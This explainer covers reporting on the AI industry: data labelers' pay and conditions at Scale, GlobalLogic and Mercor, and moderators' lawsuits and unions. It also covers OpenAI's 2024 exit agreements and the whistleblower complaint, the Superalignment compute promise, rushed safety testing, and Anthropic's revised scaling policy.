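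Scale's terms let it withhold payment for work it considered inaccurate. Jonas Valente, a researcher at Oxford University, objected that this in effect let the company decide whether to pay after the work was done. His institute gave Remotasks one point out of ten for its labor standards. Scale said it was disappointed but proud of the flexible work it offered. The Post's findings alarmed Philippine officials, but they admitted that they weren't sure how to regulate the platform, and they worried about stifling a new industry. Two years later, the news site Equal Times found Scale workers in the Philippines still reporting pay below the legal minimum, according to SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies.

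### The raters who check Google's answers

In richer countries, labelers earned more but had many of the same complaints. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* recounts a 2023 Bloomberg report that contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's first chatbot, earned as little as $14 an hour and worked at a frantic pace. In September 2025 Varsha Bansal of The Guardian published a longer investigation, for which she interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom she quotes, reprinted it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

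GlobalLogic's raters score replies from Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in its search results. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", many of whom had advanced degrees. One rater's time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, which had to cover reading, checking and scoring about 500 words. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, let Bansal name her. She had taken a job as a "writing analyst" without being warned that it would involve violent and sexual material. She said she had panic attacks and got no mental health support.

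Bansal also asked how such conditions affected the product. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who had less than a week's training, said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, though she was not an expert on the subject. Google said the ratings were one of many data points that helped it measure its systems and did not directly affect its algorithms or models. If Jackson-Artis's account is accurate, Google's statement does not describe all the work, because she supplied information as well as rating it.

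Bansal also saw guidelines that GlobalLogic sent raters in April 2025. A model could repeat hate speech, harassment or sexually explicit material without violating the safety rules, as long as it had not generated the content itself. Sawyer said that raters had treated racial slurs more strictly the year before. Google said that its hate speech policy had not changed. But in December 2024 it had added a clause to its rules on prohibited uses of AI that allowed exceptions where the public benefit outweighed the harm. Google's written policy on hate speech may have stayed the same while raters approved replies that they would have failed a year earlier.

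### Lawyers, screenwriters and other professionals

By 2026 labs were also paying professionals for their judgment. A computer can test code by running it, but no such test exists for a legal memo or an advertisement, so labs hire people in those fields to write tests. A worker invents a request that a client might make, writes the ideal answer and draws up a detailed checklist for grading the model's answer. Labs sometimes want only "stumpers", requests that their current model fails.

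Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor, the best-known company in this business, in 2023, and investors have valued it at $10 billion. It places tens of thousands of experts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October that recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for lawyers. These rates are a poor guide to typical earnings. Mercor (2026) put its payouts at more than $2 million a day in March, and the company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If it pays that much seven days a week, the average is roughly $470 per person per week.

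The most detailed account of the work is Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), again for The Verge and New York, which draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Nearly all the Mercor workers interviewed said that as projects went on, the demands grew, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. One project for Meta, tagging Instagram videos, paid $21 an hour and had around 5,000 people in its chat channel. In November 2025 Mercor ended it early and invited them to a new project at $16 an hour, which turned out to be the same job. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states but that people already on the project could continue.

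Software recorded what workers did on their computers, and Mercor could deduct time it classed as unproductive. A former television producer was so afraid of being dropped for slowness that he switched the tracker off and kept working for free. Mercor told The Wall Street Journal that the software made sure people were working during the hours they billed and not using AI to do the job, which it had caught some of them doing. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) reprints the Journal's article. The concern is real because clients are paying for human expertise, and one worker admitted to Dzieza that she had asked chatbots to help her write a task after Mercor cut its target from eight hours to three and a half.

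A Mercor spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that project work can pause or end at any time and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Her explanation addresses the complaint about sudden endings better than the one about the pay cut, since people on the Meta project were offered the same work again at lower pay. Many workers had turned to Mercor after losing other jobs, in some cases to AI. A documentary-maker told a colleague that the work was like "being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave". Some workers did well, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month.

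### Lawsuits, unions and laws

CJR credits Perrigo's 2022 article on Facebook's moderators with leading to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to unionize. In January 2023, eight days before TIME published the OpenAI story, Sama announced that it would give up all work with sensitive content, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook. The decision spared staff from handling such material but eliminated about 200 jobs in Nairobi, according to TIME. Workers sued over the layoffs, which numbered 260 according to People of Color in Tech (2023), and accused Sama of union-busting.

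In *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), a case before Kenya's labor court, the moderators sued Meta as well as its contractor. Labs and platforms routinely tell reporters that the contractor is responsible for its own staff, and a court can test that argument in ways a reporter can't. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the union and a Swiss nonprofit later traced the flow of data from 39 African countries through subcontractors to clients such as Meta and OpenAI.

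Four people who had worked on ChatGPT, Richard Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, gave up their anonymity in July 2023. *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023) reported that they asked parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama and to regulate technology companies' work in Kenya. They said the material had left them with post-traumatic stress disorder. OpenAI acknowledged that the work had been "challenging", according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*. Sama said it had given staff full notice that the project was ending. In an account carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Kairu told a reporter that Sama had moved him to labeling images of cars but nobody had followed up on how he was coping.

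New legal protection has been slow. When Fairwork (2025), an Oxford project that rates employers, assessed Sama in December 2025, Kenya's parliament was still considering a business law bill from 2024. In April 2026, Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer for the moderators in the Meta case, linked new layoffs at Sama to weak protections across the industry (Owuor, 2026, *Mutemi*).

American workers organized too. In February 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint with the federal labor board, accusing GlobalLogic of illegally restricting raters' discussions of their pay and firing a rater who had started such discussions, according to Fortune (2025). In April the raters demanded better pay and job security. "Our power was never in the law," Sawyer told The Nation (2025). The week after Bansal's investigation appeared, WIRED reported that hundreds of Google's AI contract workers had lost their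 jobs during the dispute (summarized in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*). GlobalLogic had been laying raters off since the start of the year, so the timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it.

Between late 2025 and March 2026, workers filed three class actions against Mercor. They argue that Mercor controls them so closely that they are employees, not independent contractors, and that it would therefore owe them overtime and breaks. Surge and Scale have faced similar suits, and by March 2026 Scale was settling. Glenn Danas, whose law firm is suing Mercor, compares data companies to Uber a decade ago but thinks their workers are easier to replace. Uber needs drivers in the city where it operates, whereas a data company can recruit wherever people will accept lower pay. This had already happened in Kenya, where Remotasks closed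 its training camps around the end of 2022 and labelers heard that the tasks were going to Nepal, India and the Philippines.

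## Vox on OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024

The labelers who spoke to TIME feared losing jobs that paid $2 an hour or less, while OpenAI's employees often held equity worth millions of dollars. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the American news site Vox, revealed that the company threatened to take that equity from departing employees who would not promise to stay silent. She described the exit agreement on May 17 and published the paperwork five days later.

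### Why former employees kept quiet

On May 13, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people, resigned the same week. Leike wrote only "I resigned" and waited several days to explain why. Outsiders wondered whether OpenAI had forced the two men out or they were protesting against a secret project, but former employees would not say.

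Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported a reason that former OpenAI employees stayed silent. Their exit papers included an NDA and a non-disparagement clause that lasted for life. Those who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. Even admitting that the NDA existed was a breach.

Because the agreement barred people who signed it from mentioning it, a reporter could not tell whether a former employee who declined to comment had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them. Current staff also had little chance of hearing about the terms from friends who had left.

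NDAs are common in Silicon Valley, but companies rarely threaten to take back vested equity. Employees assume that a company cannot reclaim it, just as it cannot reclaim salary it has already paid.

Readers of the first article had to rely on Piper's description of the agreement. But one former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, was free to speak because he had left without signing it, and he had confirmed publicly that this meant giving up what was probably a huge sum.

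### What the leaked papers contained

For the second article, Vox obtained hundreds of pages of documents and reproduced the most important ones. In a separation letter, OpenAI told departing employees with vested equity that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep it. A release of claims is a promise not to sue, and companies often pay severance in exchange for one. OpenAI's version added the lifelong restrictions on speech, and employees got only the equity they had already earned in return.

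The penalties went beyond equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post that appeared soon after Piper's articles, quotes a passage that made anyone who broke the agreement liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". It points out that this amount had no upper limit, so a critical blog post could in principle cost its writer more than they owned.

OpenAI also rushed departing employees to sign. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, even though the company's incorporation documents allowed 60. When one person asked for another week to review them, a representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". The representative added that OpenAI was just doing things by the book. A week is very little time to find a lawyer and have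 them read a long, complex contract, and most people gave in.

One former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat, that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" if he did not sign. In tender events, or tender offers, a private company occasionally lets current and former employees sell their shares, so someone excluded from them might wait years for any money.

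OpenAI drew its authority for this from the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled its equity. Under those documents, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce the equity of anyone it fired to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and decide who could take part in tender offers.

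### A worked example

Piper's sources had vested equity on the order of $2 million at stake when they left OpenAI.

| What the employee does | What the documents let OpenAI do | What the employee has left |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and never criticizes OpenAI | Decide when, and whether, the employee may sell | $2 million, but no cash before a sale |
| Refuses the first set of papers | Cancel the equity after 60 days | $0 |
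| Refuses the later set of papers | Exclude the employee from tender offers | $2 million on paper, with no way to sell it in a tender offer |
| Signs, sells $500,000 of shares, then criticizes OpenAI | Cancel the other $1.5 million and sue for damages | $500,000, less any damages |

The $2 million already belonged to the employee, who risks losing all of it by refusing to sign. Refusing preserves the freedom to criticize a former employer, which most people will rarely want to use. Someone with no particular grievance on their last day will probably sign, and will still be bound if they learn something alarming five years later.

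An employee who signs can reduce the risk by selling shares whenever OpenAI holds a tender offer. Once they have sold everything, they have no equity left to lose, but they could still owe damages.

OpenAI could exclude someone from share sales instead of canceling their equity. This would make the equity nearly worthless to a person who needed money, but OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity.

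### OpenAI's replies and the documents

OpenAI did not answer Piper's questions before the first article appeared. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was a change, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

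OpenAI's claim that it had never canceled anyone's equity may well be true, because Vox did not report a case in which it had. Kokotajlo believed that he had surrendered his, but the documents gave him good reason to think so whether or not the company had done anything yet. OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity in the future contradicted what it had been telling departing staff in writing, and that written threat could keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out.

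On May 18 Altman posted an apology. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote.

Piper then read to the end of the incorporation documents to see who had approved them. The signature page, dated April 10, 2023, had three signatures, all Altman's. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, the company did not directly answer.

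Altman may have been telling the truth, but only if he signed documents giving his company power over its employees' savings without taking in what they said. That is possible, since chief executives sign many papers that lawyers have drafted and may not read every clause. But these clauses were unusual enough that a lawyer might be expected to mention them.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote. But Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. It is harder to believe that Kwon missed the condition there, since the letter stated it in plain language. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the NDA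 itself, in one case as late as April 29, 2024. If Kwon had the timing right, OpenAI had probably noticed the problem by then.

The change of tactics is also hard to explain as an oversight. Somebody at OpenAI responded to a former employee's legal objections by dropping one threat and writing another, though it isn't clear who authorized this. When Piper asked whether the company would keep excluding people from share sales, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This addressed people who join competitors, but Piper had asked about people who refuse to sign.

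On May 22 and 23, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would also release former employees from the clauses they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. Piper called this a huge step beyond Altman's apology. She still wanted OpenAI to promise that nobody would lose the chance to sell shares for refusing to sign or for criticizing the company, which it had not done.

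### Whether a court would have enforced the agreement

Piper consulted four experts in employment and labor law. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

A contract normally requires each side to give the other something of value, which lawyers call consideration. OpenAI's agreement listed the employee's vested equity as the consideration, so a former employee could have argued that the company was offering only what they already owned. OpenAI could have replied that its incorporation documents had always made the equity conditional on signing a release. A judge would then have had to decide whether employees knew of this condition when they accepted equity as pay, and whether a "release" could reasonably include a lifelong ban on criticism.

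One person who signed now works at METR, an independent organization that tests AI labs' models or reviews their incidents. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, this person recalled assuming at the time that the non-disparagement clause could not possibly cover true or reasonable criticism. They later got legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. As far as they could remember, fear of losing money had never affected their decisions. They thought ordinary confidentiality agreements and informal pressures did more to keep lab employees quiet. For example, employees might worry that a lab would stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends.

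This weakens Piper's explanation a little. Some former employees would have stayed silent without the clause, and the NDA alone covered anything they had learned at work. But the people she interviewed were nervous about retaliation even after Altman's apology. Someone with $2 million at stake may not want to test a clause in court, and the seven-day deadline made it hard even to consult a lawyer.

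### How many people OpenAI released

OpenAI sent its release letters on May 23. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had confirmed it was releasing "a majority" of past employees. In the letters, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity, whether or not the recipient had signed the exit agreement.

Even if OpenAI had released most former employees, many could still be bound, and those people were forbidden to say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former staff and estimated that more than 500 might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported their release. The list included people with senior jobs at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, and the paper asked how someone could evaluate or regulate a company they might have promised never to criticize.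 It proposed that every former employee who was free to speak should say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more conspicuous.

Both figures were unreliable. The 500 were people who might have signed, and the writers removed several names after learning that those people never had. The five were a severe undercount, as one former employee explained in the comments on the post. The release email had freed this person to criticize OpenAI but had not clearly lifted the ban on revealing that the agreement existed. The former employee wrote to the personnel department for permission to mention it and got it, but someone less persistent might have said nothing.

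Piper said in the discussion that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone. She had interviewed about half a dozen former employees before the letters went out, and all of them later told her they had received one. They had nothing obvious in common that would have led OpenAI to pick them. She had not heard from anyone the company had left out. People who signed before 2019 did not always get a letter, but they could get released by asking. Her evidence is better than a count of public statements, because a person who was still bound could have contacted her anonymously.

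She also said the main exception was people with mutual agreements. Sutskever had one, and she thought the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI probably did too. The group was small, but its members had been in the meetings reporters most wanted to know about.

The letters also left some legal doubt. At least one said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and that intention could change. The METR employee noted that the original contract required both parties to sign any change, so it was unclear whether an email from OpenAI alone was binding. In practice, OpenAI would have found it very hard to sue someone after telling them in writing that they were free to speak.

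### The complaint to the securities regulator

Piper's articles were about contracts that restricted public criticism of OpenAI. In July 2024, whistleblowers at OpenAI raised the separate question of whether its contracts also stopped employees from talking to the government. They had filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, and followed it with a seven-page letter on July 1. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) was the first report of the letter.

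Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have led to penalties against workers who took concerns about the company to federal regulators. OpenAI had also made employees waive their right to whistleblower compensation, according to Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs*. The SEC pays people a share of the fines that result from their information, so a waiver removes a large part of the reward for coming forward. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. They also asked it to check whether the company's reforms since May complied with SEC rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

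An SEC rule forbids both private and listed companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law. OpenAI's contracts could violate this rule even if nobody had ever tried to report anything, so its whistleblowers did not need to argue, as Frances Haugen did, that a company had misled its shareholders.

The exit agreements that Vox reported on do not settle whether OpenAI restricted reports to regulators. A ban on public criticism is legal evidence of such a restriction only if the contract makes no exception for those reports. The whistleblowers' complaint also covered employment agreements, which people sign when they join.

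Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who had campaigned against restrictive NDAs for over a decade, obtained the letter from the whistleblowers. His office shared it with reporters, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On August 1 Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, after his staff had spoken to OpenAI's staff twice and requested records. He asked for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees since 2023 had requested OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

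A week later two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, sent Altman questions about whistleblower protections and conflicts of interest. They asked whether the federal government would need to intervene, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024).

### Exit terms at OpenAI and other labs since 2024

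The Information reported that OpenAI had removed the policy that tied vested equity to non-disparagement and had introduced new rules for handling whistleblowers' complaints. Anthropic had introduced similar rules first. Both companies had lobbied against proposed laws to protect whistleblowers, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin organization that supports insiders, asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, another developer, which The Information did not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

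Anthropic also had secret agreements with former employees. In the summer of 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity but had routinely put such clauses in severance agreements. He said that it was now removing them and that anyone who had signed one could say so, and he expressed regret that some of the agreements had been unclear about this. A former employee replied that his agreement had been clear and had explicitly forbidden him to reveal its existence.

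Anthropic's secrecy was as strict as OpenAI's, but its threat was milder, because an employee who turns down severance keeps everything they have already earned. Google and Meta employees receive publicly traded shares, so the companies cannot use tender offers to control when they sell. One commenter on the *Canaries* post, who had also worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, described only a temporary non-solicitation clause there.

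In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over fears about AI safety. Axios reported in a headline that he "gave up his equity" to leave (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He gave up pay he had not yet earned, as anyone who quits before a vesting date does, so his case differs from Kokotajlo's, though the two sound similar. His sacrifice was real and makes his concern more credible, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic punishes people for refusing to sign something.

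Departing researchers now criticize the labs more openly. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter. He warned that "the world is in peril" but did not give a specific reason for leaving. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) counted him among several people who had recently left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and publicly raised concerns.

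Ordinary NDAs still limit what such people can tell the public. Ivan Vendrov, who worked in a junior role at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, published *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* in October 2026. He explains that he favored emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them did not violate the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed. He hoped that former colleagues and people at other labs would fill in the rest.

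## Safety departures and promises that reporters checked

Four days after Vox first described OpenAI's exit agreements, Fortune reported that the company had not kept one of its best-known safety commitments. Fortune started from a promise published on OpenAI's website, and other reporters have since checked AI labs' promises in much the same way.

The reporter records the exact wording and date of a public promise, because the company may describe it differently later. The reporter then looks for people who would know whether the company kept it, such as the team that was supposed to benefit, or for records such as budgets and test results. Before publishing, the reporter asks the company to respond. Vague wording is often the biggest problem, because it can make it impossible to say for certain whether the company broke its promise.

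### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* that such systems could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction, and that it had no way to steer them. It planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it with vast computing power to solve the rest of the problem.

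The team therefore needed a lot of computing power, which the industry calls compute. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Ten months later both men had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals,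 and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

The team published one substantial paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Six sources is a lot for a team of about 25, even if some worked elsewhere in the company. A few days earlier, a report summarized by OODA Loop had cited only one team member, who said OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. Leike supported the claim under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

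Kahn's sources all agreed about the shortfall but disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. The disagreement makes it less likely that the sources had coordinated their story.

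However, Kahn cited no budget documents, and his sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or vested equity. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to his questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker gave a more precise figure in April 2026, reporting that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

### Why OpenAI could dispute the verdict

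One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source described three ways of spreading the 20% over four years. In the table, 100 units stand for all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| What the promise might mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Would 1 to 2 units be enough in year 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | No |
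| 20% in equal parts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |
| 20%, mostly at the end | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 14 to 17 | Yes |

The New Yorker's figure would mean OpenAI broke the first two versions of the promise but not the last. The conclusion also depends on what the 1% to 2% is a share of. If it is a share of all the compute OpenAI had by 2024, and that total had tripled since July 2023, then 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one, enough to meet a promise of 5% a year.

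OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", so the more OpenAI bought afterwards, the smaller the promised amount became as a share of the total. Many people thought the promise covered a fifth of all the company's computing power, and the South China Morning Post said in its headline that the project would use up that much.

The announcement was also unclear about who would get the compute. OpenAI said it was dedicating the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its main research bet but expected "many teams to contribute".

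In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on "research on AI safety". They cited Kahn's article in a footnote. Their wording was looser than the original promise. It left out "to date" and replaced the control of superintelligence with AI safety in general. OpenAI also used the broader term in its reply. It said the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that the company was still upholding it.

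OpenAI was right that it had mentioned other teams. But in 2023 it described making ChatGPT safer and reducing misuse and bias as existing work that the new team would add to. If OpenAI counts that work towards the 20%, it has changed the promise.

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still provide the full amount, and Fortune's headline that it "never delivered" was slightly too strong. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI still planned to do so in 2024, since it refused the team's requests, never gave the team a schedule and then disbanded it.

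### The departures of 2024 and the open letter

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on May 17, 2024. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024), who covered the posts for Fortune, reported that Leike ended by telling his former colleagues he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

Altman and Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said they wanted to keep improving safety work. They put more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about controlling future ones. The company moved the remaining Superalignment researchers into its wider research organization. Holmes considered the case for this move in The Information article *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. Researchers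 who work alongside the people building a model may influence it more than a separate team would, but they no longer have a leader whose main job is to argue for their budget.

At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the preceding months, by Kahn's count. More followed over the summer, and in August Fortune (2024) named eight, including co-founder John Schulman. Nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers reportedly left in the months after it dissolved the team, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*.

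So many departures from one field suggest something was wrong, but people also leave because they are tired or have better offers. Most of these researchers did not publicly accuse OpenAI of anything specific. Leike's posts were more useful to reporters because he complained about a resource that OpenAI had publicly promised, and other people could have seen OpenAI withhold it.

On June 4, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about the risks of the technology, and asked AI companies to exempt employees from those agreements. Kevin Roose reported on the letter in The New York Times. Daniel Kokotajlo, an organizer of the letter who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, told him that the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first.

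Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect "jaw-dropping allegations". It found one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the Times article. He said some employees thought that Microsoft had not tested an updated GPT-4 properly before adding it to Bing, its search engine. The company denied this at the time. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns.

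Platformer acknowledged that the agreements might explain why the accusations had so little substance. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence for accusations nobody has made. The signers had stronger support for their request for permission to speak, since Vox had already published the contracts. Senator Chuck Grassley made the same connection when he wrote to Altman that August, citing the letter and a new Washington Post report on how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, the model that could hold a spoken conversation.

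### How long OpenAI tested its models

In 2023 OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would test new models for serious dangers, such as helping people build biological weapons. OpenAI also set up a preparedness team and a protocol for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which it defined as an event that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. GPT-4o was the first big test of the protocol.

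Three people told The Washington Post that OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush through the tests so that the company could launch the model in May 2024. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, and OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing had begun.

A member of the preparedness team defended the tests but confirmed much of this account. He said a week had been enough, but the schedule was "squeezed" and the team told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again." He had foreseen the problem and agreed with Murati and other leaders in April that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also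 warned the company's Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to review the results.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognized that the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it, so the Post did not show that the company had broken its promise to the White House. Employees had also expected GPT-4o to pass, but they complained that OpenAI had treated the tests as an afterthought. The party supports their complaint, because it suggests the company had assumed the result. The same habits could have done real damage if the next model had been more dangerous. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group in London, told the Post that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies followed their internal policies.

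Held also said that OpenAI would allow more time for the process in the future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers less time. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. OpenAI's staff and outside groups were getting just days to assess new models, as Windows Central also noted, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months. A person testing a model at the time called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

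The comparison with GPT-4 is striking but not entirely fair. OpenAI said it had automated many of its tests, and a computer can do in hours what once took people weeks. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, thought it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes another Financial Times finding, which automation does not explain. OpenAI had committed to testing whether someone could make its models more dangerous through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on specialized material. For example, a model that gives only general answers about viruses might become much more useful to a weapon-maker after extra training in biology. These tests need special data and outside experts, and the newspaper reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models.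 In the safety report for o3-mini, a newer model, OpenAI mentioned a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for a fine-tuned o3-mini.

This was the stronger part of the investigation because it concerned a particular test that OpenAI had promised to run, and readers could look for the results in the company's own safety reports. OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. But the newspaper had asked about OpenAI's own commitment, which did not depend on an industry standard.

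A former technical employee also criticized OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", which are unfinished versions of a model. OpenAI said these were almost identical to what it released. Small later changes probably don't matter if a checkpoint passes by a wide margin, but the tests may be weak evidence about the product if the checkpoint barely passes or much of the training is still to come.

Within days of the report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without first publishing a safety report, according to Georgetown Law. The next day, it published revised preparedness rules under which it would consider releasing models it classed as "high risk".

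### Anthropic changes its pledge

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise than OpenAI had. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training any model that reached a given level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In February 2026 TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge. An Anthropic executive told the magazine that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

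TIME could establish the change without a leak, because anyone can compare Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the earlier versions. The policy lists those versions and their dates, and includes an appendix on how the company's commitments depend on its competitors.

Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). The company also plans to issue a detailed risk report two to four times a year and to set out its safety goals in a "roadmap".

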